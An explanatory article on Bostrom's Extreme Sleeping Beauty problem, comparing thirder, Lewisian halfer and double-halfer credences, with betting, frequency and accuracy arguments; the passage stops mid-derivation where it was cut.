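# Extreme Sleeping Beauty: the Sleeping Beauty problem with a million awakenings

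## The Sleeping Beauty problem and the version with a million awakenings

The Sleeping Beauty problem is a puzzle about probability and memory. Researchers put a woman, Beauty, to sleep and toss a fair coin to decide how many times they will wake her. A drug erases each awakening from her memory. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin lands heads? Most philosophers who have written about the problem answer either 1/3 or 1/2. In *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, Nick Bostrom (2006) raised the number of awakenings on tails from two to 1,000,001 and called this version Extreme Sleeping Beauty. He argued that both answers then require Beauty to be absurdly certain about a coin toss.

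### The original problem

Adam Elga brought the puzzle to philosophers in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000). In its usual telling, Beauty falls asleep on Sunday. Researchers wake her briefly on Monday, then give her a drug that makes her forget the awakening and sends her back to sleep. If a coin toss lands heads, she sleeps until the experiment is over. If it lands tails, they wake her again on Tuesday, and the Tuesday awakening feels exactly like the Monday one. Beauty knows all of this beforehand. The question is how confident she should be that the coin landed heads when she wakes and nobody tells her the day.

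The researchers may toss the coin before they wake Beauty on Monday or wait until Monday evening, since they need the result only to decide whether to wake her on Tuesday. Elga and David Lewis, the philosopher who first replied to him in print, agree that Beauty's answer should not depend on when the coin is tossed. The drug does not have to be possible either, since, as Elga notes, it is enough that Beauty believes the set-up is as described.

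Philosophers call a degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1, a *credence*. Before the experiment Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2, because she knows the coin is fair. What makes the case hard is that on waking she is ignorant of two different things. She does not know how the coin falls, which is a fact about the world, and she does not know whether today is Monday or Tuesday, which is a fact about her own place in the world. Information about who, where or when one is goes by the name of *self-locating* (or indexical) information. A claim that combines the two, saying what the world is like and where in it one stands, is a *centred proposition*. Beauty has three to consider:

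- H1: the coin falls heads and today is Monday.
- T1: the coin falls tails and today is Monday.
- T2: the coin falls tails and today is Tuesday.

T1 and T2 describe the same course of events from different days. Someone who knew the whole history of the world, including the coin toss, could still be unsure which was true. Bostrom calls short stretches of a person's conscious life *agent-parts*. If the coin lands tails, two agent-parts of Beauty have the same evidence, and neither can tell which one it is.

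Most of the reasoning about these possibilities relies on two rules. The first is a narrow indifference principle, which Elga, Lewis and Bostrom all accept. If Beauty knew that the coin had landed tails, she could not tell Monday from Tuesday, so she should give T1 and T2 equal credence. The principle applies only to awakenings that feel alike and belong to the same course of events, so it does not determine how to weigh H1 against T1.

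The other rule is *conditionalization*, the standard Bayesian account of learning. On learning E, one's new credence in X should equal one's old credence in X given E:

P(X given E) = P(X and E) / P(E)

This means ruling out every possibility that E excludes and scaling up the probabilities of the rest by the same factor so that they add to 1. For example, someone who assigns probability 1/6 to each face of a die, and then learns that the number rolled is even, now assigns 1/3 to each of two, four and six.

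### Three pairs of answers

Suppose that a few minutes into the Monday awakening, the researchers tell Beauty what day it is. A complete answer to the problem gives her credence in heads both on waking and after this news. The two credences matter equally, and the main positions disagree about which pair is correct.

*Thirders*, including Elga, hold that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3 when she wakes. It should rise to 1/2 when she learns that it is Monday, because the coin might not have been tossed yet. They divide her credence on waking equally among H1, T1 and T2. Learning that it is Monday rules out T2 and leaves H1 and T1 equally likely.

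*Lewisian halfers* say that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 on waking. They argue that she always knew she would wake, so she has learned nothing about the coin. She assigns 1/2 to H1 and 1/4 each to T1 and T2. If she then rules out T2, H1 is twice as probable as T1, so her credence in heads rises to 2/3.

*Double halfers* say 1/2 at both stages. But starting from 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, conditionalization gives Lewis's 2/3, so a double halfer who accepts that starting point has to explain why the rule does not apply here in its ordinary form.

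The mathematician Peter Winkler, in *The Sleeping Beauty Controversy*, a survey from 2017, has a homelier case that separates the three camps. In trials of a new sleeping pill, half the subjects slept through the night. The other half woke once in the middle of it, went back to sleep, and had forgotten the episode by morning. Charlie takes the pill in a bedroom with blackout shades and wakes with no idea whether it is night or morning. A thirder would have Charlie give credence 1/3 to the pill's having worked, and raise that to 1/2 at the sight of daylight. On the Lewisian view Charlie should start at 1/2 and go up to 2/3. For a double halfer the sun makes no difference. (Darkness behind the shades would settle the matter for everyone: the pill has failed.)

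Winkler counted about a hundred articles on the problem and judged that thirders had become the dominant group, though he added that papers are not votes. Joel Pust, who defends 1/2, had conceded that most people writing on the subject favour 1/3. Smaller groups include people who think each answer is right for a different reading of the question and people who think the question has no answer.

### Earlier sleepers

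Puzzles of this kind used very large numbers before Bostrom. Elga credits the name "Sleeping Beauty" to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who first came across such examples in unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. Later accounts of Zuboff's examples describe a single sleeper and a huge number of days. In these accounts, the sleeper wakes every day if the coin lands one way and only once, on a random day, if it lands the other.

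Zuboff's published case, in the 1990 paper *One Self*, has a different design. It imagines an enormous hotel with a drugged sleeper in each of countless rooms. In the hard version, the organizers toss a fair coin 75 times for each sleeper and wake that person only if the tosses match a pattern chosen in advance. Everyone else sleeps forever. In the easy version, they wake everybody. A guest wakes and hears both accounts from equally trustworthy visitors. Zuboff argues that the guest must infer that the easy game is 8 septillion (an 8 with 24 zeros) times more likely, because the guest's own awakening is that much more likely in the easy game.

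Zuboff took the figure from another calculation, the odds against the conception of one particular person and both of that person's parents, assuming 200 million sperm cells each time. Seventy-five tosses give odds of about 38 sextillion to 1, roughly two hundred times shorter, but the error does not affect the argument. Zuboff used the argument to support universalism, the doctrine that all conscious beings are the same person. Zuboff reasoned that on the ordinary view of persons, each of us has won something like the hard game, and that a view on which we could not have lost is far more credible.

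So the large number in the hotel case describes the sleepers and the odds. Each guest wakes at most once, and no drug erases the memory of waking. A guest in the hard game was almost certain not to wake, so waking up clearly gives the guest new information. Beauty, by contrast, was certain to wake at least once however the coin landed. Thirders and halfers disagree largely about whether finding herself awake can still be evidence about how it landed.

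The more direct precursor of Elga's problem is an example that the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1997, in a journal volume about decisions under imperfect memory. Its central puzzle was the absent-minded driver, who must take the second exit from a motorway but cannot remember, on reaching an exit, whether he has already passed one. Piccione and Rubinstein gave reasons for two different answers to their sleeper example and endorsed neither. By the time Elga wrote, the number of awakenings on tails was two, and it remained two in most of the literature.

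### Bostrom's version

Extreme Sleeping Beauty differs from the original problem only on tails, when Beauty is "awakened on a million subsequent days", with the same drug each time. The million days come after Monday, so there are 1,000,001 awakenings on tails and one on heads, which makes 1,000,002 centred possibilities. Bostrom accordingly labels the tails awakenings T1 to T1,000,001. Some later authors use exactly a million awakenings on tails, which slightly changes the fractions below but nothing else. The experiment would last more than 2,700 years, but Beauty need only believe in the set-up, as Elga remarked about the drug.

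The same arithmetic applies to all three positions when tails leads to N awakenings. The thirder's credence in heads is 1/(N + 1) on waking and 1/2 after learning that this is the first awakening. The Lewisian halfer's is 1/2 on waking and N/(N + 1) after learning the same thing.

| Credence in heads | Original: on waking | Original: told it is Monday | Extreme: on waking | Extreme: told it is Monday |
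|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/1,000,002 | 1/2 |
| Lewisian halfer | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1,000,001/1,000,002 |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The chance that a fair coin lands heads twenty times in a row is 1 in 1,048,576. The thirder's Beauty wakes up about as sure of tails as one should be that such a run will not happen. The Lewisian's Beauty wakes up thinking heads and tails equally likely, and becomes about that sure of heads when someone tells her it is the first day.

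Bostrom justifies the large number by saying that "the structure of the situation does not depend on the particular numbers involved". Elga's derivation of 1/3 uses the indifference principle and the premise that on Monday a fair coin has even chances. Neither premise depends on how many awakenings follow tails, and nor does Lewis's argument that Beauty learns nothing by waking. Anyone who accepts one of these arguments for two awakenings but resists its result for a million must therefore explain where it fails. With two awakenings, the rival credences are 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, none of which is extreme enough to provoke a strong intuition. Using a million awakenings enlarges the effect of each principle, which makes it easier to judge whether one believes it.

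Bostrom is also motivated by a larger question that includes Sleeping Beauty, which is how to combine self-locating information with ordinary information about the world. A principle that looks harmless in Sleeping Beauty may cause problems in other cases.

### Why near-certainty is hard to avoid

Beauty cannot avoid both extremes by starting with a credence other than 1/2 or the 1/3-style answer, as long as she follows the two rules given above.

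Let p be her credence in heads on waking, where p can be any number strictly between 0 and 1. Her credence in tails is then 1 − p, and by the indifference principle she divides it equally among the 1,000,001 tails awakenings. Her credence in "tails and Monday" is therefore (1 − p)/1,000,001. Her credence in "heads and Monday" is p, because if the coin lands heads she wakes only on Monday.

Now she learns that it is Monday. A million tails possibilities disappear, and two possibilities remain, with credences in the ratio

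p : (1 − p)/1,000,001

Conditionalization preserves that ratio. Before the news, her odds on heads (her credence in heads divided by her credence in tails) were p/(1 − p). Afterwards they are

1,000,001 × p/(1 − p)

The multiplier is the same whatever p was. The derivation doesn't depend on whether the coin is fair or whether waking is evidence. If Beauty wakes with a credence of 1 in 100 in heads, her odds on heads rise to about 10,000 to 1 once she hears the day.

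Suppose Beauty wants her odds on heads never to be more lopsided than k to 1 in either direction, before or after the news. The news can then raise those odds from 1:k to k:1 at most, a factor of k². That factor has to be at least 1,000,001, so k has to be slightly more than 1,000. The most even compromise therefore makes her about 99.9 per cent sure of tails on waking and about 99.9 per cent sure of heads as soon as she sees a calendar. This is hardly an improvement on either of the standard views, each of which leaves her undecided at one of the two stages.

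In the original problem, the same calculation gives a multiplier of 2. Beauty can move from 1/3 to 1/2, from 1/2 to 2/3, or, with the even compromise, from about 0.41 to about 0.59. She is never close to certain, so the conflict exists with two awakenings but is too small to trouble anyone.

Keeping moderate credences throughout the extreme case therefore requires giving up or reinterpreting one of the rules. Beauty could in principle drop indifference. If her credence that it is Monday, given tails, were w, then learning that it is Monday would multiply her odds on heads by 1/w, and a large enough w would keep the shift small. But to limit the multiplier to ten, she would have to give a tenth of her tails credence to one awakening out of 1,000,001 that feel exactly alike. According to Winkler, Patrick Hawley goes further and denies that Beauty should be uncertain of the day at all. Bostrom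 keeps the indifference principle and questions conditionalization instead. He argues that the Beauty who knows it is Monday is a new agent-part, and that the usual statement of the rule omits this change.

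## The thirder answer: on waking, heads is almost ruled out

Bostrom treats the thirder's credence of 1/1,000,002 in heads as a reason to give up the thirder view. Thirders accept the number, and some find it obviously right.

### Elga's argument with 1,000,001 awakenings on tails

Elga asks what Beauty would think if she learned one further fact, and works back from there to what she should think without it.

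Suppose that on waking she learned that the coin had landed tails. By the indifference principle she should then give the same credence to each of the awakenings T1 to T1,000,001. Learning "tails" removes only H1, so these credences must have been equal beforehand:

P(T1) = P(T2) = … = P(T1,000,001)

Now suppose she learned instead that it was Monday. Only H1 and T1 would remain. Let the researchers toss the coin that night, as the set-up allows. Beauty's credence in heads is now a credence about a fair coin that nobody has tossed, and Elga holds that it should be 1/2, whatever may depend on the result. So

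P(H1 given H1 or T1) = P(H1) / (P(H1) + P(T1)) = 1/2

which means that P(H1) = P(T1). All 1,000,002 possibilities therefore have equal credence. They sum to 1, so each gets 1/1,000,002, and H1 is the only one in which the coin lands heads.

A weighted average gives the same figure. Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 if it is Monday and 0 if it is any later day. Two of the 1,000,002 possibilities fall on Monday, so she gives Monday a credence of 1/500,001, and her credence in heads is half of that, 1/1,000,002. Elga uses this kind of average to explain how Beauty's credence can change between Sunday and Monday, although she has learned nothing that rules out a possible course of events and nobody has drugged her yet. Her position in time has no bearing on the coin on Sunday, but it does when she wakes, because being awake on any day after Monday would mean tails.

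### Is it 1/2, given Monday?

Bostrom finds it hard to believe that Beauty should have such "rather excessive confidence" about a fair coin that may not have been tossed yet. Part of this worry is easy to answer, because a thirder Beauty is almost certain that Monday is long past and the coin has already been tossed. If she learned that it had not been tossed, her credence in heads would return to 1/2. Her confidence is still strange, though, because it comes entirely from waking up, which she knew she would do.

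The thirder argument then depends heavily on the step "given Monday, heads is 1/2". Bostrom argues that this step is based only on intuition, and examines two principles that might support it.

Under Lewis's Principal Principle, people should match their credence in an outcome to what they believe its objective chance to be. The chance of heads on an untossed fair coin is 1/2, so the principle seems to support the credence Elga needs. But Lewis made an exception for people with "inadmissible" information, which bears on the outcome without going through the chances. A time traveller's report of how the coin will land is an example, and Bostrom suggests that "today is Monday" could be another. On Lewis's theory, chances summarize patterns in what happens in the world and are not meant to cover where in the world somebody is. Thirders and Lewisians disagree about whether the exception applies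 to Beauty, so the principle cannot settle their dispute.

The other candidate is Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which requires present credences to agree with the credences one expects to have later. Beauty's credence in heads on Sunday is 1/2, so one might argue that the credence she foresees having once she knows it is Monday should also be 1/2. Bostrom replies that the principle fails where people forget or suspect that they have forgotten. Someone who has spent a dry day in the garden may know that in a year they will give 1/2 to its having rained that day, but that is no reason to give it 1/2 this evening. On Monday Beauty has not had the drug, but she cannot know that. Thirders also have trouble appealing to the principle, since Elga points out that their answer of 1/3 violates it. The violation is larger in the extreme case, where Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 on Sunday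 and she knows it will be almost 0 by the next morning.

Later writers have tried to offer arguments rather than rely on intuition. Ackermans (2024), in *Sleeping Beauty*, argues that "today is Monday" is admissible after all. Once Beauty knows that she is awake and that it is Monday, the only rule that still connects the days with the coin is the one about waking her on Tuesday, and she has no independent way of knowing whether that will happen. Thomas, in *Doomsday and objective chance*, restates the Principal Principle so that it covers people who do not know their location, and applies the new version to Sleeping Beauty.

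Arguing for the halfer side, Zhang (2026) objects in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* that the late toss adds information. If the researchers toss on Monday night instead of Sunday, learning that it is Monday also tells Beauty that the coin is still untossed. Zhang compares the thirder to the eighteenth-century mathematician d'Alembert, who counted three equally likely cases for two tosses of a coin: heads at once, tails then heads, and tails twice. The first case is twice as likely as either of the others. But the comparison works only if H1 is already known to have probability 1/2, which Zhang's calculation assumes and Elga denies. Ackermans's argument is stronger, because halfers must still explain what learning the day could reveal about a coin that nobody has tossed.

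### From awakenings to people

If there is only the intuition to go on, Bostrom proposes to judge it by its other consequences. In *Beauty and Doppelganger*, Beauty wakes only on Monday, however the coin lands. On tails, the researchers create another person, who wakes on Tuesday with the same apparent memories as Beauty and experiences that feel just like hers. The waking woman cannot tell whether she is Beauty or the double. Elga has defended the indifference principle for different people as well as for different days, so each step of his argument applies here. It gives a credence of 1/3 to each of "I am Beauty and heads", "I am Beauty and tails" and "I am the double and tails". With a million doubles, the credence in heads is 1/1,000,002.

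The coin is unnecessary. Bostrom makes the doubles depend instead on whether the trillionth decimal digit of π is even. That isn't a matter of chance, but the result is the same as long as Beauty's prior credence is 1/2. This leaves the general rule that one's own existence favours hypotheses on which more people are in one's situation, in proportion to their number.

This rule is close to the *Self-Indication Assumption*, the principle that one's own existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist, in proportion to their number. Bostrom argues against that assumption with the *Presumptuous Philosopher* thought experiment. Physicists have narrowed the theories of everything to two, which they consider equally plausible. On one theory the cosmos contains a trillion trillion observers, and on the other a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists are preparing a simple experiment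 to decide between them, but a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary because the theory with more observers is about a trillion times more likely. If the observers are also indistinguishable from oneself, the thirder's reasoning leads to the same conclusion.

There is a real example in cosmology. An infinite universe almost certainly contains infinitely many people with experiences just like yours, while a finite one may contain only a few. Bostrom concludes that a thirder who already gives the infinite universe any credence should become certain of it. By this reasoning, astronomers who measure the density of the universe to learn whether it is infinite would be wasting their money, and even two centuries of overwhelming evidence for a finite universe would not justify the thirder in changing their mind.

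One can stop this argument by refusing to go from days to people. Kierland and Monton (2003), in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*, measure how wrong a credence is by the square of its distance from the truth (1 if the proposition is true, 0 if it is false). If Beauty wants to minimize the expected *total* of these errors over all her awakenings, she should choose 1/3 in the original problem. If she wants to minimize the expected *average* error per awakening, she should choose 1/2. They regard both aims as permissible. With 1,000,001 awakenings on tails and a credence of x in heads, the expected total error is

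½(1 − x)² + ½ × 1,000,001 × x²

which is smallest at x = 1/1,000,002, while averaging still gives 1/2. When the other awakenings belong to other people, though, Kierland and Monton allow only the average. Beauty has reason to care about all her own mistakes, but she shouldn't make her own beliefs less accurate to reduce the errors of strangers.

Kierland and Monton worry in particular about a hypothesis on which the world splits every second into a billion copies. Applying the thirder's reasoning to duplicates multiplies the odds on this hypothesis by a billion every second. Someone who started with a credence of one in 10³⁰ would be nearly certain of it within four seconds. Frank Arntzenius, who accepts the reasoning, told them that he gives the hypothesis a prior credence of exactly 0. They find that unreasonable, since no testimony, even from God, could then change his mind.

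Their distinction lets a thirder about days avoid the Presumptuous Philosopher problem. It doesn't help with Extreme Sleeping Beauty, as Bostrom remarks in a footnote, because all the awakenings there are Beauty's own. He adds that a physical theory might also imply something about how often a single person wakes, and the Presumptuous Philosopher problem would then arise again in a more far-fetched setting.

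Other thirders contest the intuition about doubles. Ackermans, whose main argument for 1/3 concerns a Beauty who dreams before she wakes, changes the order of events so that the researchers create all million doubles on Sunday night but wake them only if the coin lands tails. Everyone, Beauty included, has a lucid dream on the morning of their possible awakening. The dreamer should be almost certain that she is a double and so will wake only on tails. If she then wakes, near-certainty of tails seems natural. That is hard to dispute, but the change matters because the doubles now exist on heads too and sleep through it, so each dreamer risks never waking, like the guests in Zuboff's hotel. In Bostrom's version nobody fails to wake on heads, and whether that difference should count is the original question.

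Thirders can also counterattack with the *Unpresumptuous Philosopher*, who reasons as a Lewisian halfer. When she hears that one theory has a trillion times as many observers as another, she stays undecided. Then physicists work out where in the cosmos the Earth would be on each theory. This is the equivalent of telling Beauty that it is Monday, and it makes her virtually certain of the theory with *fewer* observers, while her presumptuous colleague goes back to being undecided. Similarly, in the infinite case, if she knows that she lives within some finite region, she is certain that the world is finite. Knowing the age of a spatially finite universe would be enough to convince her that it will not last forever. So the Lewisian is no less presumptuous than the thirder, but only becomes so after learning her location. This argument works against anyone who conditionalizes on the location,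 but not against double halfers.

### Frequencies and bets

Thirders also have an argument that does not rely on the disputed step. If the experiment is run a thousand times, with 500 heads and 500 tails, Beauty wakes 500 times after heads and 500,000,500 times after tails, so 1 awakening in 1,000,002 follows heads. Elga mentions this argument for the two-awakening case and adds that it still holds when the experiment is run only once.

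Halfers reply that the frequency argument counts the wrong things. Zhang imagines a coin-toss game that pays 1 for heads and 2 for tails. In the long run, a third of the winnings come from heads, but nobody would say that heads has probability 1/3. Bostrom accepts the frequency argument when the experiment really is repeated, but denies that it applies to a single run.

*Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) tries to derive the thirder's answer from a single run of the experiment by introducing an outsider, Prince Probability. His credence in heads is 1/2 until he opens Beauty's sealed laboratory and sees whether she is awake. In the extreme case, if he opens it on a randomly chosen day out of the 1,000,001 and finds her awake, he should lower his credence to 1/1,000,002. The paper argues that being awake is informative for Beauty too. Unlike the prince, however, she could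 not have observed that she was asleep.

Bets seem to offer a more practical test. Suppose that at every awakening Beauty can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. She buys one winning ticket if it landed heads and 1,000,001 losing tickets if it landed tails, so she breaks even on average at a price of 1/1,000,002 of a dollar. If only one ticket per experiment counts, she breaks even at 50 cents. Thirders take the first price as the measure of her credence because it fits the bet she faces on waking, while halfers say it only reflects how many times she has to pay.

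Neither price proves much, because both camps can arrive at both. When one randomly chosen ticket counts, a thirder notes that today's ticket is sure to count on heads and has 1 chance in 1,000,001 of counting on tails. This exactly cancels her confidence in tails, and she pays 50 cents. When every ticket counts, a halfer can reason that she will decide the same way at every awakening, so that buying today means buying 1,000,001 tickets on tails. She then refuses to pay more than the thirder does. Treating one's choice as evidence of one's other choices in this way is characteristic of *evidential decision theory*. *Causal decision theory* counts only what the present choice brings about. The highest price Beauty will pay when every ticket counts depends on both her credence and her decision theory:

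| | Causal decision theory | Evidential decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/1,000,002 | about one in a trillion |
| Halfer | 1/2 | 1/1,000,002 |

The evidential thirder counts the extra awakenings twice, once in her credence and once in her bets, so she turns down tickets she ought to buy.

Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, proves a general result about the left-hand column. A decision problem is *additive* if Beauty's choices do not affect how often she wakes or what she knows when she does, and her total payoff is the sum of what she earns at each awakening. In every additive problem, a thirder who follows causal decision theory gets the highest expected total. A halfer who follows it sometimes gets less. For example, suppose Beauty wakes twice on tails, and at each awakening "left" pays 3 if the coin landed heads and "right" pays 2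 if it landed tails. The halfer expects 3/2 from left and 1 from right, so she chooses left every time, for an expected total of 3/2. Choosing right every time has an expected total of 2. The thirder does well because she weights each awakening by the probability of the toss that leads to it, and the expected total weights it the same way.

Conitzer does not think this settles the matter, and he has a good reason. In another of his games, which has no coin, Beauty wakes three times and presses a button each time. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. If she assumes that her other two choices match, pressing Right now always gains her $100. So she presses it every time and ends up with $100, although there is nothing wrong with her credences. Additive problems exclude such failures of coordination,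 but a halfer may still ask why Beauty, once awake, should care about the total she expected on Sunday.

Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, objects to maximizing expected winnings, since anyone who does so will stake everything on a favourable bet and eventually go broke. His Beauty instead follows the Kelly criterion, betting the fraction of her wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run. With two awakenings on tails and even odds, she should stake a third of her wealth on tails each time she wakes. She gets this answer whether she plans on Sunday with a credence of 1/2 in heads or calculates on waking with a credence of 1/3. Abramowitz also proves that a thirder who accepts only bets that make her wealth grow is safe from any Dutch book (a set of bets, each acceptable to her, that together guarantee a loss), while a halfer with the same policy is not.

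On a logarithmic scale, growth in wealth adds up over awakenings, so this is close to Conitzer's result with a different payoff, and a halfer can resist it in the same way. It also doesn't make the extreme case look more moderate. With 1,000,001 awakenings on tails, Beauty would follow the formula by staking all but two millionths of her wealth every time, and she would lose almost everything if the coin landed heads, which happens half the time.

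### Which way the large number pulls

In *The Sleeping Beauty Problem Amplified*, the mathematician Tanya Khovanova independently had the same idea as Bostrom but drew the opposite conclusion. She modeled her version on the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant chooses among three doors and many people refuse to believe the correct answer until they imagine a hundred doors. She gave Beauty a hundred awakenings on tails, arrived at 1/101 for heads, and hoped halfers would see that 1/2 could not be right. When she found Bostrom's version with a million awakenings, she thought he agreed with her and had made "the same argument". Scientific American's *Why the ‘Sleeping Beauty Problem’ Is Keeping Mathematicians Awake* also uses a million extra awakenings to make 1/2 look illogical.

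The article then argues against thirders with a race between Usain Bolt and Taylor Swift, in which Beauty wakes once if Bolt wins and 30 times if Swift does. It claims that thirders have to bet on Swift, which is wrong because a thirder multiplies the prior odds by the number of awakenings. If Swift's chance of winning is one in a million, Beauty should put it at about 30 in a million when she wakes. An example like this is a problem for thirders only if the number of awakenings is large enough to outweigh the improbability of the event.

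A variant from 2026 does this with a biased coin. God tosses, once only, a coin with a 0.999 chance of heads. On heads he creates one copy of a person, on tails a million copies. Everyone created has to guess the result, and a wrong guess means torture and death. The thirder's odds of heads to tails are

0.999 × 1 : 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 0.999 : 1,000

so the thirder's credence in heads is about 0.001. The halfer's stays at 0.999. Replacing the copies with awakenings of one person leaves the arithmetic as it is.

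Since the copies are exactly alike, suppose they all make the same guess. If they guess tails, as the thirder does, there is a 0.999 chance that one person dies, so the expected number of deaths is just below one. If they guess heads, as the halfer does, there is a 0.001 chance that a million die, so the expected number is a thousand, although it is very likely that nobody dies. Both sides accept these figures, but they aren't enough to determine which guess is safer for a copy who cares only about surviving, because that depends on how likely it is, for this copy, that the coin landed heads.

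## The Lewisian halfer answer: on learning it is Monday, heads is almost certain

If Beauty reasons as a Lewisian halfer, she wakes with a credence of 1/2 in heads, however many awakenings follow tails. This becomes a problem when the researchers tell her it is Monday, because she must then be almost certain that the coin landed heads.

### From one half to near-certainty

Lewis argues that only new evidence relevant to the coin could change Beauty's Sunday credence of 1/2 in heads. Waking up gives her no such evidence, because she always knew she would wake, so her credence stays at 1/2.

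By the indifference principle, she divides the other 1/2 equally among the tails awakenings and gives each of them 1/2,000,002. Once she hears that it is Monday, only H1 and T1 are left:

P(H1 given H1 or T1) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2,000,002) = 1,000,001/1,000,002

This is about 99.9999 per cent, and the researchers may not toss the coin until that evening. Bostrom calls such a credence "rather gutsy".

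According to Lewis, the day matters because learning that it is Monday gives Beauty evidence "about the future: namely that she is not now in it". Until then, for all she knew, it might have been one of the later days, when she is awake only if the coin landed tails. Ruling out the one later day in the original problem raises her credence in heads by 1/6, while ruling out a million later days raises it by almost 1/2.

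### Why the day counts and waking does not

Bostrom objects that Lewis treats two similar pieces of information differently without saying why. Beauty learns something about her place in time when she hears that it is Monday. She also does when she wakes, since she learns that she is in the experiment and that Sunday is over. Suppose the researchers toss the coin just before they wake her on Monday. On waking, she learns that the toss has happened, which puts her in "the future" in Lewis's sense. If learning that she is not in the future can change her credence in heads, learning that she is in it might change it too. Bostrom says that without an argument against this, Lewis is only assuming that her credence on waking is 1/2.

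Bradley (2007), in *Bayesianism and Self-Locating Beliefs or Tom Bayes Meets John Perry*, gives a reason for Lewis's answer. A passenger starting a rollercoaster ride can see the top of the loop and knows she will get there. When she does, she gains the new belief "I am at the top", but it resolves none of her uncertainty, so it should not change her mind about a coin. A lost walker who finds her position on a map does learn something she was unsure of. Bradley holds that only the walker's kind of discovery can be evidence about the coin. Waking up is like reaching the top of the loop, and hearing that it is Monday is like reading the map. Bradley (2011), in *Self-location is no problem for conditionalization*, defends the same distinction.

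This answers the charge that Lewis is being arbitrary, but a thirder need not accept it. Elga agrees that waking does not surprise Beauty but thinks her credence should change anyway. The two cases also differ, as Bradley admits, because the passenger knows exactly where she is throughout the ride, while Beauty goes from knowing the day to not knowing it.

Bradley (2012) argues in *Four Problems about Self-Locating Belief* that what evidence supports depends on how it reaches the observer. In his example, an urn with a hole contains one small ball if a coin landed heads, and one small and one large ball if it landed tails. If only small balls fit through the hole, a small ball is certain to come out either way, so seeing one is no evidence about the coin. Bradley compares this to waking, because Beauty can only observe days on which she is awake. If any ball fits through the hole, a small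 ball always comes out on heads but only half the time on tails, so seeing one favours heads. Hearing that it is Monday seems to be like this second case. With a million large balls beside the small one on tails, seeing a small ball would unsurprisingly favour heads by 1,000,001 to 1.

But no one selects one of Beauty's awakenings the way someone draws a single ball from the urn. On tails, she experiences all of them. Bradley concedes that talk of selection is a metaphor here, and the thirder can reject the metaphor.

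Bradley also argues that Beauty's credence in heads no longer has to match the known chance once she knows it is Monday. Had she learned that it was a later day, her credence in heads would have dropped to 0, whatever the chance was. Her credence before the news has to be an average of the credences she would have after each possible answer, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. Since learning that it was a later day would lower her credence below 1/2, learning that it is Monday must raise it above 1/2. The less likely it is to be Monday if the coin landed tails, the more her credence rises. In Extreme Sleeping Beauty that probability is 1/1,000,001, which is close to 0, the limit at which Bradley says she should become certain of heads.

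The averaging is correct, but it gives Lewis's result only if Beauty starts at 1/2. A thirder who wakes with a credence of 1/1,000,002 in heads also drops to 0 on hearing that it is a later day, and rises to exactly 1/2, the known chance of heads, on hearing that it is Monday. So this argument works only for someone who already accepts Lewis's first step.

### Beauty the High Roller

Bostrom makes the Lewisian's confidence expensive in a case he calls *Beauty the High Roller*. The researchers wake Beauty on Monday and, after an hour, offer her a bet on ten tosses of a fair coin. If all ten land heads, she wins $1,000 and the experiment ends. Otherwise she loses $100,000, and they put her back to sleep with the drug and wake her again on each of the next million days. They offer the bet only on Monday, so Beauty can work out the day from the offer. (In the paragraph that leads up to the case,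 Bostrom has ten heads bring the extra awakenings. The case itself and his calculation both require them to follow a loss.)

Beauty is about to refuse when David Lewis's ghost appears and does the sum for her. The prior probability of ten heads is 1/1,024. After ten heads Monday is the only day she wakes, while after any other result it is one of a great many. The ghost compares

ten heads and Monday: 1/1,024 × 1

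any other result and Monday: 1,023/1,024 × 2/1,000,002

and finds that Beauty should be 99.8 per cent sure of ten heads. Her expected gain is then

0.998 × $1,000 − 0.002 × $100,000 = $998 − $200 = $798

so the ghost advises her to take the bet. The 2 in the second line comes from a footnote, where Bostrom apparently counts Monday as two agent-parts, perhaps because Beauty spends one hour not knowing the day and then learns it. If Monday counts once, like every other day, the figure is 99.9 per cent and the expected gain is nearly $900.

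When a thirder wakes up, she gives ten heads a probability of about one in a billion. When she learns that it is Monday, this rises to 1/1,024. She refuses the bet because she would expect to lose about $99,900. Double halfers also refuse.

This bet is much harder for a halfer to explain away than the tickets that Beauty could buy at every awakening. With the tickets, the halfer could object that she pays a million times on tails and only once on heads, but she makes this bet once whatever the result. If 1,024 women took the ghost's advice, about one of them would win $1,000 and the rest would lose $100,000 each. Bradley argues that losing bets reveal irrational credences only if the size of the bet does not depend on the result, and this bet meets that condition. Beauty would also pay up to about $99,900 on Sunday for a promise that the researchers will not let her bet, but on Monday she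 would pay hundreds of dollars to cancel that promise.

### Accuracy instead of evidence

Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, reaches Lewis's numbers with a different argument. He asks which plan for revising her beliefs Beauty should adopt on Sunday to make them as accurate as possible. For someone with a reliable memory, the best plan is conditionalization, adjusted for the passage of time. If Beauty followed it, she would wake up certain that it was Monday, because on Sunday she knew that Monday came next. But if the coin landed tails, the drug would reset her mind every night, and she would be just as certain, and wrong, on every later day. Schwarz therefore counts the accuracy of her beliefs at every awakening where they recur.

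He then has to weigh one awakening on heads against many on tails. Kierland and Monton found that adding up the scores on tails gives the thirder's answer and averaging them gives 1/2. They allowed both methods, but Schwarz argues for averaging. He imagines Fred, whose body a machine destroys overnight and rebuilds on a moon called Monday. If a coin lands tails, the machine also builds a copy on a moon called Tuesday. If Fred goes by the total, he should wake with a credence of 2/3 in tails. By the same reasoning, anyone who gives some credence to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which people constantly split, should become ever more confident in it without any relevant evidence, which Schwarz finds implausible.

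Averaging also produces the Lewisian's second number. Let x be the credence in heads that Beauty plans to have when she hears that it is Monday, and measure errors by their squares. If the coin lands tails, Monday is one awakening in 1,000,001, so the part of her expected average error that depends on x is

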